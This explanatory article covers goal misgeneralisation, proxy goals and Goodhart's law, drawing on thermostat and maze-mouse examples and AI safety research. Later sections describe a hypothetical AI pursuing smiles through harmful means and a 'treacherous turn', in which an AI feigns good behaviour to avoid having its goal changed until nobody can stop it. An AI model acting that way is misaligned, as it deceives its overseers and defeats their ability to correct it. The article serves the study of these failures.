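# How goals set in one environment fail in another, in evolved and designed systems

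## What it means for a goal to fail in new circumstances

A goal that works well in one environment can work badly in another, even when the system pursuing it is as skilled as before. This can happen wherever something shapes a system to reach certain outcomes, whether an engineer building a heating controller, a company training a language model, or natural selection acting without intention on a species. The shaping always happens under particular conditions, and when those conditions change, the system may skilfully bring about results that nobody wanted. Biologists study such failures in animals whose surroundings people have altered. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, study them in trained programs.

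A household thermostat shows how a goal can fail in new circumstances. Suppose a family installs one in the hall and sets it to keep its sensor at 20°C. Through an ordinary winter this keeps the whole house warm, because air moves between the rooms and the hall cools when the bedrooms do. Then somebody lights a fire in the hall, beside the sensor. The sensor rises above 20°C, the thermostat switches the heating off, and the bedrooms get cold.

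The device is working correctly. Installers know a milder version of this problem. Save on Energy's *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency*, a Canadian advice page, warns householders to keep thermostats out of direct sunlight and away from lamps and televisions, which can cause "false readings". These readings are accurate for the air at the sensor but misleading about the rest of the house.

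An optimising system is a process or device that steers outcomes towards those that score high on some measure. The thermostat is a simple one, since it can only switch the heating on or off. The intended goal is what the designer or owner wants, here a warm house. The specified objective is the measure, reward or instruction that the system receives, here a hall sensor reading of 20°C. Natural selection is also an optimising system, but it has no intentions. Its closest equivalent to an intended goal is inclusive fitness, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

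### Four ways to end up with cold bedrooms

Suppose first that no one lights a fire, but the sensor jams at 25°C. The heating stays off and the bedrooms freeze just the same, but now the device doesn't control the temperature anywhere, even beside its own sensor. Replacing the sensor fixes the problem. This is a capability failure, in which the system stops acting competently in the new circumstances.

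A new sensor would not solve the problem with the fire, because the device is working competently and the problem is that its specified objective differs from the intended goal. Holding the hall at 20°C was a proxy goal, one that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in the original circumstances but different behaviour in others. An evening with a hall fire is a distinguishing situation, because keeping the hall at 20°C requires the heating to be off while warming the bedrooms requires it to be on. The fire also brings a distribution shift, a change in how often a system meets each kind of situation, including kinds it never met before. A change in frequency alone is enough, as when a family that used to light the fire at Christmas starts lighting it every night and a rare nuisance becomes permanent.

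Cold bedrooms do not even require a change in the house. Suppose the family buys a stronger controller, which works a separate valve on every radiator and searches for the cheapest way to hold the hall sensor at 20°C. It finds that it can open the one radiator under the sensor and shut all the others. The weather, the house and the objective are what they were. The difference lies in the option set, the actions or plans that a system can find and carry out. The old thermostat could warm its sensor only by warming everything, and this clumsiness protected the family. (The general tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once something optimises it hard goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

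The remaining way a thermostat could leave a house cold is through learning. Some thermostats already learn a little. PNNL describes models that record how long a house takes to reach the target temperature and, within a week or so, learn when to start heating. This learning doesn't change the target the owner set.

Now suppose a controller learns the whole job. Its maker gives it a thermometer and a valve in every room and trains it on many simulated houses. Every hour it receives a reward, a number that is high when all the rooms are near 20°C and low when any of them is not. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, to increase the total reward. The reward is correct because it scores exactly what the family wants. In all the training houses, however, the rooms warm and cool together, so a policy that reads only the hall thermometer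 earns nearly the maximum reward. If training happens to produce that policy, the first fire in the hall will leave the bedrooms freezing again, even though nobody gave the controller an instruction about the hall.

This is goal misgeneralisation: a trained system stays competent in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. The term comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, who stressed that a better-written objective does not fix the problem when the original objective was correct. A few training houses with fires in the hall would have helped the family, because the same reward would have given the hall-only policy a lower score there.

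Real AI systems can be prone to more than one of these failures at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for policymakers, notes that developers train models on mathematical objectives that tend to leave out some of what they want. A company that wants a product to give accurate and helpful information may train the model to predict the next word in a text, which leaves a gap between the specified objective and the intended goal. The report also notes that safety training added later may not hold for all inputs, and that users can sometimes get round it by writing in a language that was rare in the training data. If the model can barely read the language, it may have failed to recognise the request as harmful, which would be a capability failure. If it reads the language well and helps anyway, goal misgeneralisation is the better description.

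### How to tell what goal a system has learned

A trained controller consists of adjusted numbers and has no setting that shows its goal, as a thermostat's dial does, so researchers have had to decide what it means to say that such a system has a goal at all. They usually define the learned goal by behaviour, as the goal that best explains what the system does. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

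*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step, given the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The test records what a policy does in the new environment and compares how probable that behaviour would be under two hypotheses. The first is that the policy is an "agent" that acts to gain some reward, so the probability of the behaviour is averaged over many candidate rewards. The second is that it is a "device" following some unoptimised rule, so the average is taken over many such rules. The case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent hypothesis makes the behaviour more probable but the policy scores badly on the reward that its designers used. The same calculation ranks the candidate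 rewards, and so suggests which goal the policy seems to have.

The two definitions mostly agree, but Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task well. Without the bedroom thermometers, the trained controller could not look after the bedrooms on a fire night, so Shah and colleagues would call the cold bedrooms a capability failure. The test of Langosco and colleagues requires only goal-directed behaviour with a low score, so it would count the same case as a goal failure. The stricter definition seems more useful because it distinguishes a system that could have done what we wanted but did something else from one that lacked the information to do it.

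The same behaviour can also fit more than one goal. What the controller did on the night of the fire is consistent with both "hold the hall at 20°C" and "hold the warmest room at 20°C". Only a fire in some other room would show which goal it had.

During training the ambiguity is worse, because the intended goal also fits the record. The data therefore cannot settle which policy emerges. That depends on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias often to favour proxies, which may yield reward more often along the way than the intended goal or depend on simpler features, as a rule about one thermometer is simpler than a rule about eight.

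In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe the dangerous kind of distribution shift with two numbers. They call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one, so training there never penalises pursuing the proxy as well as possible. The share of distinguishing situations is α in training and β in deployment, where β is larger. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely when α is close to zero, because the reward hardly ever penalises the wrong goal, and it matters most when β is close to one. Both conditions hold for the controller that was trained without any hall fires and then used by a family that had a fire every night.

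### Why competence can make things worse

A system that stays skilled but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops working. Shah and colleagues showed this with an agent that moved through a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly around the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward, even though it could observe its own past reward. It scored well below the 0 or 1 that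 an agent would usually have scored by standing still or moving at random.

Langosco and colleagues write that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while an incapable agent risks only accidents. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the researcher Paul Christiano had earlier called these two kinds of failure malign and benign.

Some accidental failures do serious harm. A thermostat with a jammed sensor can burst the pipes just as one misled by a fire can, and for a device with one switch the difference hardly matters to the people in the house. It matters more as a system gains options, because a system that can do more can also reach worse outcomes that an accident would be unlikely to produce. A more competent system also undoes simple corrections. If the family closes the radiator under the sensor, the stronger controller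 will open the next nearest one. Its competence also hides the fault, because the display in the hall shows a steady 20°C, whereas someone would soon notice a jammed sensor.

### Two early accounts

Long before the experiments, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who hand a task to a machine should be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People usually quote this warning without its condition, which is that the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that its owners lack the information to step in before the action is complete. If a machine with the wrong purpose is slow, someone will notice and turn it off before it does much harm.

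Wiener's examples keep to that condition. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to direct a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Wiener added that the techniques of such a war would change so much that, by the time anyone had gathered enough experience, the conditions it came from would no longer hold. He was describing a distribution shift, decades before the machine-learning experiments above.

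Wiener assumed that a machine acts on the purpose put into it. This is a fair assumption for a programmed factory but not for a trained system. Goal misgeneralisation therefore goes beyond his warning, because designers may put in exactly the purpose they want and still get a system that pursues a different goal resembling it.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Herbert Simon (1996) argued more generally that serving a purpose involves three things: the goal, the character of the artefact and the environment in which it performs. A sundial is a good clock in Phoenix, a poorer one in Boston and useless in an Arctic winter. A clock for a rolling ship needs delicate properties that a mantelpiece clock does not. Simon therefore treated an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment, its own substance and organisation, and an outer one, its surroundings.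 He applied the same analysis to anything adapted to a situation, including evolved organisms.

When a system fits its environment well, Simon argued, its behaviour reveals its goal and surroundings but very little about its mechanism, because many different mechanisms would behave alike. A bridge in normal use is just a level surface for vehicles, and we learn what its materials are like only when it is overloaded. Simon had limits of performance in mind, which are capability failures, but his point also applies to the goals of trained systems. Through a winter without fires, the trained controller would behave the same whether its policy looked after the house or the hall.

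### What kinds of evidence there are

The thermostat example makes these failures easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that they are common or serious. Five kinds of evidence bear on that question. Mathematical results can prove that a failure is possible, or even unavoidable, under stated assumptions, though real systems may not meet those assumptions. Animals and people in altered environments provide cases that no researcher built to make a point. Biologists studying these cases must show that the organism is still competent and that a once reliable cue is misleading it, and they must rule out injury and scarcity as explanations.

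In computer simulations where one optimising process produces another, researchers can follow the whole history and check whether the second process comes to pursue something other than what the first selected for. With trained agents and language models, experimenters can keep the reward correct, change the surroundings, and see whether a wrong goal appears and which changes in training prevent it. Incidents in deployed systems show what happens outside the laboratory, provided that the records are good enough to distinguish between a badly chosen objective, a wrongly learned goal and a simple malfunction.

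Human evolution is the most disputed case. Comparing humans with trained agents, Langosco and colleagues observe that selection favoured inclusive fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from this about systems when engineers design, watch and can change the training.

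## Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal undetermined

When two goals call for the same actions in training, rewarding those actions does not favour one goal over the other. Much of the mathematics of this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent that behaves optimally and tries to work out which reward function it is maximising. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treated as a key difficulty. Anyone who inspects a trained agent to find out what goal it has learned faces the same difficulty.

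### Which differences between goals matter

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four different places. An agent with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would behave identically in any environment, because its rewards are the original ones with 1 subtracted and the result divided by 3.

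A less obvious change to the reward, which researchers call potential shaping, also preserves the best policies in every environment. It gives every place a score, and at each step adds to the agent's reward the score of the place it enters and subtracts the score of the place it leaves. (If later rewards count for less, the score of the place it enters must shrink by the same factor.) Along any route, whatever the agent gains on entering a place it loses on leaving, so only the score of the starting place remains. Every route from the same start therefore changes in value by the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

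Amin and Singh also describe an ambiguity that matters. An agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square x. Only x may carry a reward, or another square, y, may carry a smaller one, so that the agent goes through y whenever a shortest route to x passes that way. Both explanations fit every move in the original maze, but the experimenter can tell the explanations apart by moving the walls. One new layout reveals that y is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

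In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about an agent's reward remains when the environment stays fixed. Even with unlimited data on the agent's best behaviour, an observer can only narrow the reward down to a family of functions that make the same actions best in every state. An observer who sees only the paths the agent takes learns even less, because the reward in states it never visits could be almost anything that doesn't make a detour into them worthwhile.

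It is often enough to know which family of reward functions could plausibly explain an agent's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If the agent will only ever work in the environment where it was observed, any function in the family will do.

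Even a small change in the environment can reveal a difference between goals that had produced the same behaviour. Suppose a lever releases a piece of cheese half the time and a nut the other half. An animal that values each food at 1 and an animal that values cheese at 2 and nuts at 0 both get an average of 1 from a pull, so they will make the same choices between the lever and anything else. If the lever then releases only nuts, a pull is still worth 1 to the first animal but nothing to the second.

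Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose some actions lead to their outcomes with different probabilities in a new environment than in training. Then, for any average rewards you choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them while still giving every action the same average reward in training as the true reward function does. The result requires that rewards can vary with the outcome of an action, as they do with the lever. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, this source of ambiguity disappears.

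### A mouse that goes to the corner

These results concern an observer who infers a reward from behaviour. In training, the designers supply the reward and the behaviour follows, but good behaviour still leaves the goal undetermined. Abdel Sadek and colleagues modelled this mathematically. In their model, a level is one complete set-up of the environment, such as a maze with a particular layout and cheese location. Training draws levels from one distribution and deployment from another. A policy's return in a level is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

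As before, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is the share in deployment. The model adds a threshold, C, for the size of the damage. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

In the paper's main example, a simulated mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner of its maze. The proxy goal is to reach the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there satisfies the proxy goal perfectly but gets no reward. A mouse that runs to the corner and then fetches the cheese also satisfies the proxy goal, so the definition of a distinguishing level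 requires only one policy that is perfect for the proxy but does badly on the true goal. Whether a level is distinguishing also depends on what the mouse can do, so giving the mouse more options could make a non-distinguishing maze distinguishing.

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore count any policy whose average is within a small margin, ε, of the best as acceptable. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than β times C short of the best return there.

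The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere and does badly on the true goal wherever the two conflict. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the margin. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

A mouse that has learned the wrong goal can score slightly higher in training than one that has learned the right goal, and much lower afterwards. Suppose a mouse earns 1 if it reaches the cheese, however long it takes, and 0 if it doesn't, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99 in training, but only 0.10 if the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes. A mouse that heads for the cheese but gets lost on one attempt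 in 50 averages 0.98 in both.

| Mouse | Average return in training | Average return later | Largest shortfall in any maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Heads for the cheese, gets lost 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

The corner mouse has a higher average return in training than the clumsy mouse, although the clumsy mouse has the right goal and would do almost ten times as well after training. A training method that accepts any mouse whose average return is within 0.01 of perfect would keep the corner mouse and reject the clumsy one.

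Better optimisation would rule out this corner mouse if it brought training within 0.005 of the best average score. But if every training maze had its cheese in the corner, the corner mouse would score a perfect 1, and even flawless optimisation would not rule it out.

A developer is not necessarily safe once α exceeds ε. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 10% of the training mazes, by the right-hand wall in half of these and by the bottom wall in the other half. A mouse that fetches cheese from the right-hand wall but otherwise runs to the corner averages 0.95, which is enough to pass if the margin is 0.05. The same mouse would score 0 in a building where the cheese always lies by the bottom wall.

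### Training on the worst maze

The last column of the table suggests a remedy. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. The corner mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is not. Its average regret in training is tiny, but its worst-case regret is 1, however rare the mazes with the cheese elsewhere are.

Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. To apply it, developers can add a second program, the adversary, which searches for levels where the current policy has high regret. The policy then trains on those levels. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep finding mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse will lose reward in them until its policy changes.

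Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rule, unlike average return, excludes goal misgeneralisation. A policy that can see which level it is in could, in principle, achieve the best possible return in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore an average regret of at most ε over any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. This bound holds even if the developers don't know α, β or what the proxy goal is. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mixture of levels must also be within ε of the smallest worst-case regret.

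An adversary that looks for high regret passes over mazes where the cheese is behind a solid wall. Every policy scores 0 in these mazes, so no policy could have done better and the regret is 0. An adversary that looks for the lowest return could fill the training with them, and the mouse would learn nothing.

The guarantee is strong, but it depends on conditions that developers may not be able to meet. One is that training can include distinguishing levels. If the adversary finds levels whose regret is within η of the true worst case, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε plus η. An adversary that can rearrange the walls but never move the cheese out of the corner will find no regret for the corner mouse, whose true worst-case regret is 1, so η is 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out. Existing adversaries fall between this one and a perfect one, and in experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues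 they prevented many but not all failures.

The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the designers had always put the cheese in the corner and had wired the reward to a pressure plate under it. The plate works in those mazes, but it still rewards standing in the corner after the cheese moves. The adversary therefore detects no fault in the corner mouse, and training on the new mazes would teach every mouse to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. This is a serious limitation because designers most need a correct reward in these situations, which they have the least experience of.

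The guarantee also requires that the policy can see which level it is in. Suppose some mazes have a fork with the cheese hidden down one arm or the other. A mouse can't tell which, so it does best by choosing at random, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.5. Now consider a mouse that sees the cheese clearly in every other maze but chooses at random between the cheese and the corner. Its regret there is also 0.5, no worse than at the fork, so it still satisfies minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for this gap, and suggest closing it with a refined rule that keeps reducing regret in other levels once the worst case can't be reduced further.

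### When perfect training permits two goals

The corner mouse survived training because the training was imprecise. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume perfect optimisation in training and find that an agent can still learn the wrong goal. They ask whether developers can train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things the developers cannot check. In answering this, they prove a lemma that applies to trained agents in general.

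The lemma has three conditions. The training environment must be ambiguous between the training objective and some other goal, meaning that both have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. The other goal must diverge substantially from the training objective, meaning that in some new distribution every policy that is optimal for the other goal does very badly on the training objective. And the training method must be able to output any agent that behaves optimally throughout training. Under these conditions, the method may output an agent that pursues the other goal in new circumstances.

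To prove this, Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that pursues the other goal optimally everywhere. The two goals share their best policies in training, so the agent is also optimal for the training objective there, and the training method may output it. In the new distribution, it does very badly on the training objective. The proof requires only that the best policies for the other goal in training are also best for the training objective. This is the one-way condition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for non-distinguishing levels.

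The 2026 lemma has a stricter condition for divergence, since all the best policies for the other goal must do badly. A mouse whose goal was to spend as much time in the corner as possible would meet this condition, but one whose goal was only to touch the corner would not if it could then collect the cheese with little loss.

The lemma depends mainly on the condition that the training method is indifferent between agents. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The lemma does not apply to a method known to reliably favour the intended goal. The "impossibility" in their title therefore means only that developers cannot be certain of getting the right goal from a method that, as far as they know, might produce any agent with perfect training behaviour.

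The theorem about average return has a similar limit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that it concerns the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and does not model inductive bias. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both exist within the margin, and the proof does not show which a real training run is likely to find. Depending on which policy is easier to learn with a given method, the corner-seeking mouse might appear once in a million runs or in nearly every run, and only experiments can show how often it does.

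It can be hard to add training situations that distinguish between possible goals, as an example from Friedl and colleagues shows. A developer trains an agent to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label in the training data is right, so an agent that predicts whether the code works and an agent that predicts what the engineer would say will both score perfectly. They differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

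Adding some of that code to the training data would require someone to label it, and if the engineer does, the labels will be wrong just where the two goals differ. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that is optimal in training will reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of reporting the truth. Adding more situations that distinguish the two goals would then make the outcome worse, because the reward would favour the wrong goal instead of being neutral between them.

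### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Developers usually test a trained system on examples it did not see in training. This shows whether the system has merely memorised its training data. It does much less to reveal a wrong goal, because the new examples usually come from the same distribution as the training data, so situations where the wrong goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour are no more common than in training.

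If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will pass a million tests as easily as ten. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will include no such maze. If it is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a long series of tests will give an increasingly precise estimate of the mouse's average return, 0.99, which looks like a good result. A tester who examined the failures one by one might notice that they all happened when the cheese was away from the corner, but could not learn this from the score alone.

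Tests in different environments can reveal far more about an agent's goal, as moving the walls did in the maze with squares x and y. Amin and Singh show how quickly an experimenter could identify an agent's goal if they could rearrange its world in any way. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of places, many pairs at once, and pits the chosen places against each other in further rounds, as in a knockout tournament. This identifies the place the agent values most, and a similar tournament identifies the one it values least. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining place and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds each time to halve the remaining uncertainty. With 1,000 places, about 30 rounds would determine every value to within a thousandth of the range between the best and the worst.

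Under other assumptions, two environments can be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that act partly at random but choose better actions more often, so how often they choose each action shows how strongly they prefer it to the others. If an observer sees such behaviour in two environments that differ in a suitable way, only one reward function fits, apart from a constant added everywhere. Observing only one environment can leave large errors. In Amin and Singh's simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

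Few testers can rearrange a system's world as freely as these methods require. The methods also assume that the agent acts on a fixed reward and stays competent, in the way the theory prescribes, in every environment the experimenter builds. A trained network may get lost in a very strange maze, and its behaviour then reveals little about its goal.

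## Why a goal that was safe with few options can fail with many

A system can also go wrong when its goal and surroundings stay the same but it becomes more powerful. The stronger heating controller did this when it found that it could warm the radiator under its sensor and shut all the others. *Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out in detail a general argument about such cases by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The plan that best meets a goal may be good by human standards when the system has few options, but bad when it has more.

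### An AI rewarded for smiles

Suppose programmers want an AI to make people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. At first it can do little except the tasks people give it, and the only way to get smiles is to do those tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and learns that tickling works too. The programmers alter its goal to rule out tickling. Then it learns enough about people to see that giving them heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness than serving them well does. With advanced enough technology, its best plan might be to fill the reachable galaxies with molecular smiley faces, if those count as smiles under its goal.

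Arbital presents this as a deliberately oversimplified fable, though it adds that an early published proposal did suggest using pictures of smiling faces to convey an AI's goal.

The argument can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of an outcome by human standards, where 0 is the value of never running the AI at all. Let U be the measure that the AI maximises. Early on, the AI can find and carry out the policies in a set Π₁, and later those in a larger set Π₂. Call the policy with the highest expected U in each set π₁ and π₂. The trouble arises when

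E[V | π₁] > 0 > E[V | π₂]

People expect the weak system to leave them better off than they would be without it, and the strong system to leave them worse off, even though both use U to choose.

If the larger set contains every option in the smaller one, the highest available U can only rise or stay the same. V can rise, fall or stay the same, because it plays no part in the choice. Whether the inequality holds therefore depends on the new options. If every new way to produce smiles also made people happy, a more powerful system would be more useful.

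Arbital gives several reasons to expect that some of the new options will be bad. A goal learned from data may fit only the options the system had in training. If programmers forbid a system from tickling people to make them smile, it still aims to produce smiles, and it finds another easy way to do so once it has more plans to choose from. And choosing the option with the highest U, the system's measure of value, tends to select options whose U most overstates V, their true value. This effect grows with the number of options.

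The remedy in the maze experiments was to add training situations that distinguish the two goals, such as mazes where the cheese has moved. That is hard to do for this problem, because a weak AI can't practise refusing to rebuild the galaxy when it has no ability to do so. Giving an AI real options of that kind would create the danger programmers want to avoid.

A system that behaves well can start to behave badly as it grows more powerful, even if it gains no new options. Arbital calls this class of problem "revving into the red", meaning that intense optimisation pushes some part of the system into a strange way of working. For example, an AI might assign higher probability to simpler explanations of the universe. While it is weak, it considers only ordinary explanations and behaves sensibly. With more computing power, it also considers unimaginably larger universes, and tiny probabilities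 of enormous effects dominate its decisions. In the remaining class of problem, a system deliberately behaves well while it waits to become strong.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Suppose the smile-seeking AI understands its programmers well enough to predict that they would change its goal if it gave anyone heroin. Changing the goal would lead to fewer smiles in the long run, so the AI's best plan under its current goal is to behave as the programmers hope until nobody can stop it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* called this a treacherous turn.

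A treacherous turn differs in what the AI expects beforehand. If wider options alone cause the problem, the programmers and the AI both expect the early policy to turn out well, and neither foresees the bad plan. Before a treacherous turn, the programmers still expect a good outcome, but the AI's policy includes what it will do later, so it already expects an outcome they would hate. The programmers also lose their warning. An AI that could give people heroin but could not yet resist correction would not give it to them, so the programmers would see continued success at the stage when they might have noticed the problem with its goal.

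The philosopher John Danaher stated what he called the safety test objection, that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it proved friendly. Arbital lists several ways this could fail. The fastest developers may not be careful. If nobody can build a system that passes the test, somebody may lower the standard. The AI can also affect the outside world through the people who watch it.

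The main reply is that tests give statistical guarantees about further cases from the same distribution, but a weak AI in a laboratory and a strong one outside it come from different distributions. We may still learn something about the strong AI by studying the weak one, as is often possible in science, but we then need a reason to think that the two are alike.

Yudkowsky argues that tests of outward behaviour are especially weak against a strategic system. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you ask him for five-dollar bills, and he hands them over every time. A con man would be about as likely to do this as an honest benefactor, so it is almost no evidence that the stranger is honest.

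Danaher worried that this reasoning has "profound epistemic costs", since it seems to imply that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. He later compared it to the view that smallpox might serve some hidden purpose of a benevolent God. The comparison seems weak, because a con man has an obvious reason to seem friendly, whereas it is hard to think of a benevolent plan that requires smallpox. Yudkowsky's claim is also narrower than Danaher feared, because it covers only the short-term results of outward behaviour. Developers could still learn something from a record of the system's reasoning that began before it could have learned to hide anything.

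The reply assumes, however, that the AI is good at deception. The AI must know that its goal differs from the programmers', predict what they want to see, and never make a mistake. A system that acquired these abilities gradually might try to deceive its testers before it could do so well, and they could catch it. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety the better a system understands its testers, which is one reason researchers now study language models that can recognise a test.

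### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Economists have described a related problem. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised economic models that predicted the effects of a new policy from patterns recorded under an old one. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, was that these patterns depend on people's expectations, which change when the policy does. For example, if firms hire more workers when prices rise unexpectedly, the records will show high employment alongside high inflation. But if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms will come to expect it and stop hiring more.

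*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes the two ideas as closely related. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Lucas's firms break the pattern by reacting to the policy. In the smiles example, the AI's own search for smiles is enough to cause the failure, even if people don't react to anything. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) accordingly separates four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal. Garrabrant first introduced them in a post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with examples about height and basketball.

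Regressional Goodhart happens because the highest scores are partly luck or noise. A coach who picks players by height alone will get tall people who play worse than the best player, who may be only 6 feet 3 inches.

Extremal Goodhart happens when very high scores come from circumstances unlike those in which people observed the link between the score and the goal. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.

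Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a person might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up basketball to grow taller. Practice can improve their skill, which is the measure, but it won't increase their height, which is the goal.

Adversarial Goodhart happens when others with different aims exploit the measure. If teams choose by height, hopeful players may lie about theirs.

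These mechanisms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a possibly untrue story about officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras to claim the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. The number of dead cobras had been a fair sign of progress until the payment gave people a reason to breed them.

The molecular smiley faces are mainly a case of extremal Goodhart, because smiles tracked happiness well across everything the AI could do while it was weak. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies the treacherous turn as adversarial Goodhart, because the AI makes its behaviour in training match what its programmers want to see. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as especially worrying because a system's behaviour may change sharply, often with little warning. A calculation shows that regressional Goodhart is much milder.

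### When more options only disappoint

Suppose each option has a true value V, but the system can measure only a score, U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the option with the highest score.

| Number of options | Average score of the top scorer | Its average true value | Average true value of the best option |
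|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of V and X add up to 2. The best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Half of this is true value, because V and X have the same distribution and on average contribute equally to any given total.

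The top-scoring option is always worth half its score, and the gap between its score and its worth grows from 1.09 with ten options to 2.29 with a thousand. But the chosen option also gets better as the number of options grows, and it is always worth about 71% as much as the best one available. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore recommends still choosing the top-scoring option when this is the only mechanism at work, but expecting it to be worth less than its score.

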